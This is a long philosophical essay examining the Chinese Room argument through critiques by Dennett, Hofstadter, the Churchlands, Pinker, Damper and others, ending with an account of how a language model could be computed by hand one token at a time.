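
Hofstadter and Dennett compare Searle to a magician who distracts his audience. They argue that readers who thought about the orders of magnitude would realise that nearly all the understanding must lie in the billions of symbols on paper and almost none in the operator.

They are right about the third step, but their own conclusion assumes that there is some understanding to be found. A reader who thinks about the billions of symbols will see that the operator is a small part of the system, but may still wonder whether the rest of it understands anything. Searle replied in his review that nobody could memorise so much, but that this was irrelevant because syntax alone doesn't give you semantics.

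Dennett made a more careful version of the charge in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). A program that could hold a good conversation and get a joke would need memory, knowledge of the world and much else. Dennett wrote that Searle doesn't deny that programs can have all this, but "simply discourages us from attending to it." Once we do, Dennett thinks, it is no longer obvious that there's no understanding in the room. This is a modest claim, because it could be true even if the room understands nothing.

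### Five knobs

Hofstadter and Dennett also tried to show how much of the judgement depends on the way Searle set up his story. They described a machine for generating thought experiments, with five knobs that control how someone imagines a simulation of a mind. They called whoever carries out the simulation a "demon". With one group of settings, the machine produces Searle's room. With another, it produces a case that the philosopher John Haugeland had put to Searle:

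| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's case |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level at which it copies the mind or brain | Concepts and ideas | Firing of neurons |
| Size | A room | A brain |
| Size of the demon | A normal person | Small enough to move among neurons |
| Speed of the demon | One operation every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with a brain |

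In Haugeland's case, a woman's neurons can no longer send chemical signals to one another. A tiny demon rushes around her brain and stimulates each neuron when the missing signal would have reached it. She behaves as if she were healthy. Haugeland asked whether she still thinks.

Searle said yes, because her neurons still have the right causal powers and only need some help. Hofstadter and Dennett thought he had unwittingly accepted the systems reply, since he ignores the demon, who may know nothing about what the woman is thinking, and listens to her. In his review, where the woman speaks Chinese, Searle answered that he was attributing understanding to a human brain, whereas the systems reply attributes it to a system regardless of what it is made of.

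Searle's position is consistent, since only the knob for material matters to him. But his answer concedes that the demon's ignorance doesn't settle whether the woman understands Chinese. The operator's ignorance therefore can't settle by itself whether the room does.

The two cases are hard to compare because all five settings differ. A reader who thinks that the woman understands and the room doesn't may be responding to the material, the size, the speed or a mixture. Hofstadter and Dennett begin to separate these by enlarging the woman's brain to the size of the Earth and letting a human-sized demon work at a human pace. They think this shouldn't make the systems reply any less convincing. Searle has no obvious reason to disagree, as long as we pretend that neurons could work at that size. Someone could then keep the size and speed fixed and replace the neurons with paper. Readers who change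 their minds only at that point agree with Searle that material matters, while those who changed their minds when the brain grew were responding to something that he, like Hofstadter and Dennett, doesn't think matters.

None of the knobs controls organisation directly. The second sets how finely the simulation copies the brain, but a conversation table reproduces only the replies and doesn't copy the brain at any level. So the machine has no setting that turns a conversation table into a program with state, although many critics rely on the difference between the two. Hofstadter and Dennett said that others might think of more knobs, and one for organisation would be a good addition.

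### Paper, linkages, pipes and a mill

"Slips of paper", "typewriter linkages", "water pipes" and Leibniz's "mill" can all appear in true descriptions of a machine, but these descriptions leave out different things, and some leave out more than others.

"Slips of paper", like "bits of paper", names what the symbols are written on. Even without "a few", it suggests a small pile. It also suggests something that doesn't change, whereas the operator's scratch paper changes at every step and affects what the operator does next. The phrase leaves out how the slips refer to one another. One slip may send the operator to page 900 if a certain mark is present and to page 12 if it isn't. If someone shuffled all the slips, "slips of paper" would still describe them just as well, but the room would stop giving sensible answers.

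The phrase "typewriter linkages" is more misleading than "slips of paper" because it suggests how the parts are organised as well as what they are, and it suggests the wrong organisation. It brings to mind a question table, with one fixed result for each key. A real typewriter does have a little state, since the carriage moves after each letter and a bell rings near the margin. But nobody thinks of a typewriter as a machine that remembers a conversation, even though bars and pivots, suitably arranged, can store and use information as any computer does.

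Searle used levers in a thought experiment of his own in the 1982 review. He imagined a program that simulates thirst, running on "millions (or billions) of old beer cans" that are powered by windmills and knock into one another. Each knock corresponds to a neuron firing. At the end, a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Searle asks whether anyone thinks the contraption is literally thirsty.

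Searle includes the number of parts here and stipulates that the cans follow the same pattern as the neurons, so a critic has to argue that readers don't take this in. That may well be true, since the last can is much easier to picture than the billions of knocks before it. In addition, the last can makes the machine seem simpler than a thirsty person, who would look for a drink, turn down salted peanuts and complain about the wait.

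The water pipes in the 1980 paper are similar. Searle includes their number and organisation by matching them to a brain's synapses, but "water pipes" makes people think of household plumbing. If the brain has 10¹⁵ connections and each one needs a cubic metre of pipework, the system would fill a cube 100 kilometres on each side. The pipes can also hold some state, because a valve stays where the operator leaves it. However, Searle describes the valves only as turning on and off, so pipes that learn would also need a way to strengthen or weaken connections with experience, as real synapses do.

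The mill comes from the *Monadology* (1714), in which the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. In the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the visitor would find "only parts which work one upon another" and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that we have to look for perception in a simple substance, one without parts, and not in a machine.

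Leibniz's image leaves out less than the others. He makes the machine bigger without making it simpler, and he mentions that its parts act on one another. But he doesn't describe the pattern of these interactions, and a visitor who looks at one wheel at a time won't see it. Similarly, someone walking through a giant adding machine wouldn't see any sums unless they knew which wheel positions stood for which digits and followed the carries from column to column.

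Searle can't simply borrow Leibniz's argument, because brains have parts too. A visitor to an enlarged brain would find cells and chemicals but no thirst. In his 1982 reply to Dennett, Searle says that mental states are real features of the brain at a higher level than the single neuron, just as liquidity is a real feature of water at a higher level than the molecule. So the brain may be thirsty even though no thirst can be found among its neurons, and by the same reasoning, failing to find understanding among the pipes doesn't show that the system of pipes understands nothing.

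### Describing a brain in the same way

Searle's review also includes a short account of real thirst. The kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the production of angiotensin. This substance enters the hypothalamus, a region of the brain, and sets off a series of neuron firings, which Searle thinks are a large part of what causes thirst. The account is informative, but nothing in the steps it describes sounds like thirst.

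According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker makes the point with a science-fiction story in which aliens who discover that human heads are full of meat can't believe that humans think. "Meat" is a true description of the brain, but like "slips of paper", it leaves out how many parts there are, how they change and how they affect one another.

The argument from such examples is short:

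1. Under some true descriptions, a brain sounds as if it couldn't understand anything.
2. Brains, or the people who have them, do understand things.
3. So if something sounds incapable of understanding under a true description, it may understand all the same.

This argument is sound, so phrases like "bits of paper" can't show by themselves that understanding is absent. But it doesn't show that any machine understands, because some things that sound incapable of understanding, such as meat on a butcher's slab, are incapable of it.

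The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the comparison further in a response to Searle, extracts of which Angelica (2001) posted online. He quotes Searle as writing that a computer manipulates symbols that are meaningless in themselves and have only the meaning we have attached to them. Kurzweil argues that this reasoning implies that the human brain has no understanding. If we replace "computer" with "brain" and "symbols" with "brain chemicals", the first part is still true, since brain chemicals are meaningless in themselves. But the second part becomes false. Nobody outside the brain has attached meanings to its chemicals, as programmers and users do to a computer's symbols, and yet people understand what they say. Searle would reply that this is the difference between a brain and a computer. Kurzweil's comparison counts against the inference from meaningless parts to a meaningless whole, but it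 doesn't refute Searle's claim about where a computer's meanings come from.

Searle's main answer to all these comparisons is that we already know that brains produce minds. He wrote in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He made a similar argument about consciousness in a 1995 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books. He had asked his readers to pinch their forearms, and he argued that whether the resulting pain exists isn't a matter of rival intuitions. In his view, people can be wrong about where a pain is, but if it seems to them that they're conscious, then they are.

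The pinch works better for pain than for understanding, because a student can feel sure of having understood a proof and discover in the exam that they hadn't. In the same exchange, Searle insists that the Chinese Room is about whether the man understands at all, consciously or not, so he can't simply apply the certainty about pain to understanding. He hardly needs to, though, because nobody seriously doubts that most people understand their first language, and we know this without first deciding whether meat can think.

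So the aliens' mistake gives us no reason to doubt that people understand things, but Searle's answer doesn't make the feeling about paper any more reliable. The same sort of feeling is right about ordinary typewriters and mills but wrong about brains, which we know understand despite how they sound when someone calls them meat. Before we trust it about a fluent program, we need a reason to think that the program is like the typewriter in the way that matters. Searle's reason is that the program has only syntax, and this reason is no better or worse if we stop calling the paper "bits".

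### Adding the missing complexity

Searle's defenders can also reply that readers can imagine the room with whatever complexity the critics want, such as a billion pages, a record of the conversation, knowledge of restaurants and a way of drawing conclusions from it. If the room still seems to understand nothing, that judgement can't have come from leaving these things out.

Searle was willing to imagine more than a simple device. According to Dennett, Searle agreed in conversation that a program on a silicon chip, or a suitably sped-up machine of beer cans, could control a human body in everything it does. In his 1982 reply, Searle confirmed that such a robot could behave exactly like a person and have no mental states. He compared the robot and the person to a steam locomotive and an electric one, which can pull the same train at the same speed although they work on different principles.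 But both locomotives really do pull the train, so the comparison shows that different mechanisms can produce the same result. Searle needs a case where the mechanism determines whether there is any understanding at all.

Dennett asked what the brain's extra causal powers could be, if a machine without them could control the body just as well. If they are physical, he argued, they must have effects that other people could detect in principle. Searle answered that the effects are mental states, such as conscious thirst, which neurons cause and which are features of the brain. His answer explains what he means by causal powers but gives an outsider no way to check whether the beer cans have them too.

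The reply about adding complexity answers the charge of omission, at least for readers who imagine the added complexity, but many probably don't. Someone who reads "a billion pages" may picture the same desk with a taller pile on it. Dennett's argument has the same problem. When he asks us to imagine a program with memory, world knowledge and everything else that a good conversation requires, we don't imagine it in detail either. Our sense that it might understand comes from a list of impressive abilities.

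A reader may also keep the same judgement about the room however much detail is added, and still be wrong. More detail about the parts won't necessarily reveal what they do together. For example, a description of a brain, synapse by synapse, could run to a thousand pages and would still sound like chemistry.

### Grand descriptions

Just as "bits of paper" can make a system seem less capable than it is, a phrase that suggests great size, such as Dennett's "Library of Congress", may make it seem more capable. If the library seems like a good candidate for understanding, that may be because Dennett includes its staff, who understand English and some of whom presumably read Chinese. Without them, the library is a vast number of books that don't affect one another, which makes it a poor model of a program with state. "Library of Congress" corrects the impression of size that "bits of paper" gives,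 but conveys little about how the system is organised.

Hofstadter and Dennett make a less obvious change when they suppose that the operator is simulating a Chinese-speaking woman. They complain that Searle considers only the operator and ignores what the woman says, in Chinese, about her own understanding. Readers who picture a woman will naturally believe her. But Searle disputes, among other things, that the program produces anyone who could make a claim. A conversation table with the same replies would give the Chinese for "Of course I understand", and describing it as Hofstadter and Dennett do would suggest that it also contained a woman.

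Searle noticed the same problem with technical terms. Hofstadter and Dennett described minds as "self-updating" systems of representations, and Searle objected in his review that a computer's symbols don't represent anything to the computer. In 1980 he had objected similarly to "information processing". In one sense, people process information when they answer questions about a story by thinking about what the words mean. In another, anything that takes something in, changes it and gives something out can count as processing information, including stomachs and rainstorms. Saying that a computer processes information in the first sense assumes that it understands. Saying so in the second sense is true, but doesn't show that the computer has anything important in common with a mind.

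John McCarthy wrote that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought that if this were literally true, strong AI could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats. That seems right, and it is as good a point as Dennett's about "bits of paper".

Programmers face this choice of words whenever they label part of a program. Suppose one rule in the book is to copy the shape on line 3 to line 9. The programmer might call this rule "Remember where the questioner lives". The instruction omits the purpose of the copying, while the label makes it sound as if the system already knows something about the questioner. In Searle's thought experiment, too, only the people outside the room call the batches of symbols a "story" and "questions".

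Hofstadter and Dennett did propose a limit on grand descriptions. They pointed out that one could read a Chopin piano concerto in the bubbles of a fizzy drink by using a code invented after the fact. They therefore required a mapping that stays constant over time, and denied that any such mapping would reveal a self-updating representational system in a car engine or a liver. In the room, someone who says that certain marks stand for Harbin would have to specify the marks in advance. The same marks would have to help produce the right answers when the questioner asks whether it's cold there, how far it is from Beijing and what people eat at New Year.

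A program might pass this test where a heap of paper would fail it, so we can use the test to judge whether a system represents something without relying on how impressive the system sounds. Searle could accept the result and still deny that the marks mean Harbin to anyone in the room. To answer him, a critic would have to explain how marks used this way in the conversation could come to mean something to the system, and the number of slips of paper doesn't explain that.

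## Slowness, scale and whether the intuition counts as evidence

If the rule book has a billion pages, and the operator needs only one page in a thousand to answer a question and spends a minute on each, the answer will take about two years. Some of Searle's critics think the room seems to understand nothing because we imagine it working so slowly. Others think that anything so slow really would lack intelligence, however good its answers were. Both objections raise the question of whether our judgement about such a strange system is evidence of anything.

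### The Luminous Room

In January 1990, *Scientific American* published an article by Searle alongside a reply from two philosophers. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with Searle that the Chinese Room understands nothing. But they denied that his story establishes the general principle that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, and they invented a parallel argument to show why. They set it shortly after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

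1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces alone don't amount to luminance and can't guarantee it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism don't amount to light and can't guarantee it.

To support line 3, Maxwell's opponent describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. But it is pitch-black, and the opponent concludes that nobody could make light just by moving forces around.

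We now know that this conclusion is false. A hand can move a magnet about once a second, whereas visible light oscillates roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second. The magnet's waves are about 300,000 kilometres long and extremely weak, so our eyes don't respond to them. Maxwell could say that the room is full of light of a kind too feeble to see, but Churchland and Churchland think people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. They recommend he answer instead that line 3 assumes what the opponent has to prove, that the dark room shows nothing about the nature of light, and that only further research can settle the matter.

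They also cite real examples of failures of imagination. The philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that waves in the air could constitute sound, and the poets Blake and Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could constitute light.

We can use the comparison to expose a gap in Searle's reasoning by showing that the same kind of reasoning goes wrong about light. For this purpose, we don't have to show that symbol manipulation ever produces understanding.

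Someone who wants to explain why the Chinese Room seems to lack understanding *when it actually has some* has to show much more. They need a counterpart to frequency, some respect in which the room falls short of systems that obviously understand, although it does the same sort of thing. They also need a reason to think that our judgement, like our eyes, responds to only part of the range. Churchland and Churchland don't make this stronger claim. Maxwell's room is lit although it looks dark, but they think the Chinese Room really does lack understanding, because classical programs have the wrong architecture for it.

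Maxwell's theory also had a kind of evidence that strong AI lacks. Maxwell used electrical measurements to calculate how fast electromagnetic waves should travel, and the result was close to the measured speed of light. In the late 1880s, Heinrich Hertz produced these waves with electrical equipment and showed that they reflect and refract as light does. Nobody has similarly shown that symbol manipulation has the known features of understanding. A supporter of strong AI can use the Luminous Room to justify looking for such evidence, but not to predict what the search will find.

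### Searle's reply

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, answers that the two cases differ. He says that the explanation of light in terms of electromagnetic radiation is causal at every level, whereas symbols as such have no physical powers. A 0 or a 1 can only bring about the next step in the program. Physicists could discover new facts about radiation, but the relevant properties of 0s and 1s are abstract and already well known, so he sees no reason to wait for a similar discovery about them.

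Searle then argues that if "syntax" means an abstract pattern, it has no causal powers and so is nothing like electromagnetism. If it means the hardware that runs the program, it does have causal powers. His own computers, for example, hum and give off heat. He sees no logical reason why a computer couldn't also give off consciousness, though he considers this scientifically out of the question. But that consciousness would come from the physics of the hardware, which strong AI treats as irrelevant.

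This dilemma leaves out the possibility that the hardware's organisation is what matters. When a machine runs a program, the program's pattern determines which physical events cause which others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. Searle could fairly object that a recipe specifies flour and butter, while a program can run on any suitable material. The parody shows that instructions that do nothing on paper can have effects when someone carries them out, but it doesn't show that understanding is possible without particular ingredients.

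Churchland and Churchland also accuse Searle of begging the question, because the principle that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics is very close to his conclusion. Searle replies that the principle is a logical truth, and that anyone who tries to imagine the opposite will run into inconsistencies. In his example, a bored operator decides that the Chinese symbols stand for chess moves, while someone looking through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Since nothing in the symbols favours one interpretation over the others, Searle concludes that they have no meaning of their own.

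The example shows that nobody can give the room a meaning just by choosing one. But an onlooker could also read the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker as chess moves, and the speaker would still mean what she said. So a system may have a meaning of its own even if outsiders can interpret it in many ways. Searle would say that the speaker's brain produces meaning biologically and the room doesn't, which may be true but doesn't follow from logic alone.

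Searle also complains that his critics have misunderstood strong AI. He says it claims that computers with the right programs *must* think, not just that they *might*, because running the program is all there is to thinking. He is right about the claim, but it doesn't follow that research is irrelevant. Maxwell's theory was just as general, since if light is a kind of electromagnetic wave, every wave of that kind must be light, but people still needed evidence to find out whether the theory was true.

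### Two claims about speed

Churchland and Churchland mention the tempting complaint that the room is absurdly slow, and Searle's answer that speed is irrelevant because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. Dennett and Pinker both think the slowness matters, but Dennett thinks it affects what the system is, while Pinker thinks it affects only our opinion of it.

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, writes that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He illustrates this with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that such beings couldn't have brains, because on a flat surface you can't connect five things to one another without two wires crossing. Dennett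 replies that the signals could take turns at each crossing, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore have any pattern of connections, but the waiting would make it slower.

Dennett then compares two machines that run the same program, one made of beer cans and string and about a million times slower than the other. In one sense they have the same abilities, because they compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. If the fast machine takes one second to get its body out of the way of a car, the slow one takes more than eleven days. Dennett thinks this difference lets us say that the fast machine literally has a mind and the slow one does not.

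He argues that speed matters relative to the surroundings, not that a mind appears when a machine passes some critical speed. If everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a thinker could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

This makes Dennett's argument less damaging to the Chinese Room than it first appears. By his own standard, the room is too slow to control a robot, but it has no body to protect and only has to answer letters. It is fast enough for that if the people outside are willing to wait.

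Dennett's view also changes the thesis of strong AI. He writes that having the right program isn't enough, unless "the right program" means one that can run fast enough to deal with its inputs as they arrive. Searle could welcome this as an admission that the program isn't enough by itself. Dennett would answer that the thesis was never stronger than this, and that a reply that comes too late isn't the right output.

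He thought that perhaps only organic brains could work fast enough. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. An operator who carried out one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of brain activity. The largest supercomputers now perform more than 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, although these may not be comparable with what neurons do.

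In a passage from *How the Mind Works* (1997) quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pinker argues that the room's slowness affects how people judge it. He borrows the Luminous Room example and compares the speed of computation to the frequency of light waves. Someone waving a magnet slows the waves until we no longer see them as light. Likewise, Pinker says, Searle slows the computations until "we humans no longer think of it as understanding", because understanding is ordinarily much faster.

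If Dennett is right, readers may be correct that the slow room has no mind, but they are wrong to conclude the same about a fast computer that runs the same program. If Pinker is right, they may be wrong about the room itself.

Pinker's comparison has a weakness. A wave's frequency affects what it does, since visible light triggers cells in the retina and radio waves don't. Slowing a program down delays its steps and answers without changing them, so we can't say that the room's understanding becomes too faint to notice, as light does. Pinker has to show that our *judgement* depends on speed, and for many people it may. But slowness can't be the whole reason for Searle's verdict, since he says the same about ordinary computers, which are very fast.

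### Slow thinkers and enormous ones

Maudlin rejects Dennett's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that even extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness.

Maudlin's definition of computation supports this conclusion. He describes a program by its machine table, which lists what the machine does next for each internal state and each symbol it reads. The table doesn't specify how long a step takes, so two machines that go through the same steps at different speeds perform the same computation. If that computation is sufficient for a certain experience, both machines must have the experience, even if one takes a second and the other a century. Maudlin quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who suggested that the operator and the mind the operator creates might have separate experiences, "perhaps along different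 time scales".

Maudlin's conclusion seems right about understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of aliens who process information a thousand times faster than we do. Meeting them would make us feel slow, but it wouldn't show that we had never understood our own languages. Similarly, someone who takes a week to follow a proof may understand it as well as someone who takes an hour. Dennett's point applies better to abilities with a deadline, such as catching a ball.

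Enormous size raises a similar issue. Churchland and Churchland calculate that a fair simulation of a brain would need far more people than Searle's Chinese gym could hold. They take a brain to have 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each, and they assign one person to each neuron and one fast-running child to each connection. This requires at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths.

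They think such a crowd, if it copied every pathway faithfully, might be a large, slow and oddly made brain that still worked. In their view, we should then assume by default that it would think, although they admit there is no guarantee. So they don't think slowness rules out thought. They deny that the small room understands but are ready to accept that the enormous gym does, because the two have different architectures.

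Searle replies that a single unit can do, one step at a time, any computation that many units can do in parallel. He argues that if the operator could do the same computation as the gym without understanding Chinese, the gym doesn't understand it either. The two are equivalent in the results they can produce, but not necessarily in their speed or the arrangement of their parts. Someone who thinks understanding depends on speed or physical organisation can therefore accept the equivalence but still reject Searle's conclusion.

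### An operator nobody could be

Hofstadter objected in 1980 that Searle invites the reader to identify with "a non-human which he lightly passes off as a human". An operator who memorised the rule book and passed the Turing test outdoors would have to carry out the program with far more speed and power than any person has. Readers think they know what that would be like because Searle describes the operator as an ordinary man.

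The computer scientist Robert Damper discusses this charge in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried* (2004). He reports that in 1991 Dennett credited Hofstadter with the definitive refutation of Searle and said Searle had never adequately answered it. Searle insisted that he had, and listed the occasions. Damper thinks Searle's replies didn't deal with the main criticism, but he sympathises with Searle because it isn't clear what Dennett took the refutation to be. The refutation could be that the memoriser really understands Chinese, that another person inside the memoriser does, or that no human could perform the feat.

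If the objection is that no human could carry out the operator's task, Searle has a partial defence. He can imagine an operator with more time, a longer life and a better memory. None of these amounts to knowing Chinese, and each step would still consist of comparing and copying shapes.

But it is harder to be sure how taking a vast number of such steps would affect a person. Damper recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote, and feeling that he understood multiplication better the more he used them to solve problems. He admits that the cases differ, since a child has a teacher who encourages understanding, whereas the operator doesn't even know that the symbols are questions and answers. Still, he doubts that anyone can say what it would be like to be the memoriser. He compares this to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat, of which we can form only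 a "schematic" idea.

The comparison with the bat goes a little too far. We know much more about what it's like to follow instructions we don't understand than about what it's like to perceive the world by sonar. Most readers can reasonably predict that following such instructions for a few hours would teach them no Chinese. They should be less confident about millions of years, because nobody has done it for that long.

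### Details that readers fill in

Damper's main charge is that Searle commits the fallacy of "undersupposing", a term from the philosopher Roy Sorensen's *Thought Experiments* (1992). Someone undersupposes by describing an imaginary case in too little detail, so that the audience fills in the rest without noticing. If people fill it in differently, they may think they are arguing about one case when they are imagining several.

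Damper says Searle left out "everything!" Searle doesn't explain how the program works, how it uses knowledge of the world, or how it answers a question such as what the questioner asked before the last question. Damper adds that Searle couldn't have supplied these details, because at the time nobody knew how to write a program that would pass the Turing test. Damper accepts that Searle could reply that supplying them is the job of the AI researchers whose claims he is attacking, but thinks the debate will go on for ever without a better specification.

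Leaving out details isn't always a fault, however. A geometer who proves something about all triangles doesn't specify the angles, and the proof is better for it. But the geometer must use only features that all triangles share. If they picture an equilateral triangle and unknowingly rely on its equal sides, the proof fails.

Searle left the rule book open because his conclusion is about every possible one. This works fairly well for the judgement that the operator learns no Chinese, which depends mainly on the fact that the rules identify symbols by their shapes, whatever the program. The judgement that *nothing* in the room understands Chinese is more vulnerable, because a reader may be relying on a feature of the particular system he pictures, such as a list in which no entry affects any other. Damper's charge is therefore much stronger against the judgement about the system than against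 the one about the operator.

### Far-fetched cases

Many critics also complain that the Chinese Room is too unrealistic to teach us anything. Sorensen defends thought experiments against this sort of complaint. Damper explains that Sorensen uses "antifallacy" for a good rule of inference that looks like a bad one, and discusses objections to bizarre cases under the name "Far Out Antifallacy". Sorensen holds that an objector has to show that the case is impossible in a way that matters, given the argument's background assumptions. Damper finds this cryptic, but thinks Sorensen probably means that only logical impossibility counts.

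The philosopher John Preston takes a similar view in his introduction to the 2002 collection *Views into the Chinese Room*. He thinks it is irrelevant in principle that the operator would have to work at unimaginable speed or might be unable to memorise the program. He says a thought experiment explores what would follow if something were the case, as when Einstein asked what we would observe if we could ride on the front of a beam of light.

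Preston is right that a case can be relevant even if nobody could bring it about. Strong AI is a claim about anything that runs the right program, including an impossibly fast human, so such a human can be a counterexample to it. Similarly, an impossibly large look-up table can be a counterexample to the claim that good conversation guarantees intelligence.

But a case can be relevant even if we are bad at judging it. Einstein could work out what the rider on the light beam ought to see because he had Maxwell's equations. The rider would see a wave standing still, which the equations don't allow. Damper contrasts physics, where established theory guides the imagination, with the philosophy of mind, where no comparable theory exists. He sides with the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who thought that imaginary cases too far from reality produce unreliable intuitions. He also points out that Einstein's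 intuitions about quantum mechanics were sometimes famously wrong, even though he had theory to guide him.

Damper applies the same standard to Searle's critics. He finds Copeland's kidnapped man, whose cortex runs a program he knows nothing about, as implausible as the Chinese Room. This is a little unfair to Copeland, who uses the case only to show that one statement doesn't follow from another. A single consistent example can show that, however bizarre, because nobody has to guess what the kidnapped man would feel. Searle's story, by contrast, depends on the reader's judgement about whether understanding is present.

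### When a judgement is evidence

A judgement is evidence against understanding only if people are more likely to make it when understanding is absent than when it is present. In terms of probability,

odds after the judgement = odds before × P(judgement | understanding) ÷ P(judgement | no understanding).

If the judgement is equally probable whether or not the system understands, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the judgement doesn't change the odds that the system understands. Likewise, in the Luminous Room, a magnet moved by hand would give no visible light whether or not Maxwell was right, so the darkness doesn't count against his theory.

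The operator, too, would say that he understands no Chinese whether or not the whole system understood it. In *Searle's Inside Man*, the blogger zinbiel illustrates this with a room that has one slot for Chinese and another for English. Someone asks through each slot whether the room knows what the conversation has been about. The English answer is that the operator hadn't realised there was a conversation, and the Chinese answer is "Of course I know." The operator's brain produces the English answer without consulting the rule book. zinbiel compares the operator to someone who has watched a film one pixel at a time and has to review it.

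The Chinese answer is no better as evidence, since a conversation table could give it too.

Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, each one notices when neurotransmitters wash over it, when it fires, and when it releases chemicals onto its neighbours. The neurons wrongly doubt that their activity adds up to someone who understands English, so they are unreliable witnesses too. Even if every neuron thought only in Chinese, that wouldn't show that Cole didn't understand English.

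Cole concludes that when something carries out a process, we shouldn't trust its intuitions about what the process produces. His example supports this well, because the neurons would have the same intuition in a brain that understood nothing. Their intuition therefore isn't evidence either way. But we know that Cole understands English without relying on his neurons' intuitions, and we have no such independent knowledge about the room.

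People have had a lot of practice judging whether other people understand a language, and they are fairly good at it. They also judge adding machines and doors correctly, as far as anyone can tell. But they have had no practice with a system that does as much work as a brain, but on paper and over millions of years. A reader's confidence about the room may therefore be no guide to the truth, just as a thermometer that is accurate between freezing and boiling may be useless in a furnace.

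Searle could say that he isn't relying on this sort of judgement. In the 1990 article he insists that his argument has nothing to do with common sense, because it rests on the difference between syntax and semantics. If so, the unreliability of intuitions about strange systems doesn't weaken his argument, but the story of the room no longer provides independent support for his principle. He would have to defend the principle some other way, and the chess example isn't enough to do that.

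Block thought that Searle's argument got its force from intuitions that certain things don't think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that we can and sometimes should overrule such intuitions. We might discover that certain robots belong to the same natural kind as people, meaning they share the underlying nature that explains how people think. We should then perhaps change our concept of understanding. People once classed whales as fish because of their appearance and habitat, but reclassified them after learning more about their anatomy and ancestry.

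Block can't object to Searle merely for using an intuition, since Block relies on one in his own verdict on the conversation table. But he also gave a reason for that verdict, and someone who distrusted the intuition would still need to answer the reason.

Block has shown that the intuition about the room is open to revision, but not that we already have good enough grounds to revise it. Biologists could overrule the intuition about whales because they had detailed evidence that whales breathe air, suckle their young and descend from land mammals. Nobody yet has a theory of understanding with that much support.

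### Asking people and testing minds

Some of these disputes are partly about what people think and why, which experiments could help explain, but others are about whether an extra mind exists. The psychologist Christian Kaernbach tried to test the idea that running a program may create a virtual mind distinct from both the operator and the machinery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reported negative results in 2005. A negative result counts against a virtual mind only to the extent that the test would have detected one. If a test relied on the operator's report, for example, it would be no more informative than looking for visible light around a hand-held magnet.

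Damper reports that in years of class discussions, his students were especially persuaded by the idea that any intelligence in the room lies in the manual, which a knowledgeable engineer compiled. This informal evidence suggests that they pictured a book containing much of its author's knowledge. It doesn't show whether they pictured a list of answers or a program that works them out. Also, students in an AI researcher's class may not be typical readers.

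An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving groups of readers different versions of the room. The operator might use a conversation table or a program with state, and might take a second or a century to reply. For each kind of rule book, some readers would get a description in small, everyday words and others one in grand words. The experimenters would ask readers separately whether the operator understands Chinese and whether the whole system does. They would also ask how the rule book produces an answer, to check what the readers had pictured.

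Pinker's view predicts that readers will credit a faster room with more understanding even if everything else stays the same. Damper's view predicts that readers who disagree about the room will often have pictured different rule books. If they pictured the same one, missing details can't explain their disagreement.

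## A rule book that exists: running a language model by hand

When Searle wrote, nobody could say what a fluent rule book would contain, but today anyone can download one. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, continues a text by choosing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some developers publish everything a user needs to run their models, most of which is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Foreman points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that a person with this material could perform every operation with pen and paper. If the person also had the computer's rounding rules and its sequence of random numbers, they would produce the same reply as the computer.

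### One token by hand

Suppose the people outside have been talking about Harbin and now ask in Chinese, "Is it cold there?" The operator uses a printed list to split the conversation into tokens and takes each one in turn through these steps:

1. Look up the token in a table and copy out the row of numbers beside it, about 4,000 of them in a typical model with 7 billion parameters.
2. Use the row and some weights to work out how relevant each earlier token is, then add in a blend of numbers saved from the most relevant ones. This step, attention, can bring information from "Harbin" to "there".
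3. Multiply the row by a large grid of weights, set negative results to zero, multiply by a second grid, and add the outcome to the row.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about thirty times, with new weights each time. Each repetition is a layer.
5. After the last token of the question, use the finished row to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Turn the scores into probabilities and pick a token.
6. Write that token down and take it through the same steps to get the next one.

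Real models vary in the details. velocityeleven explains in *Tracing Thought in Language Models* that each layer adds to the row instead of overwriting it, so the row carries information forward through the network.

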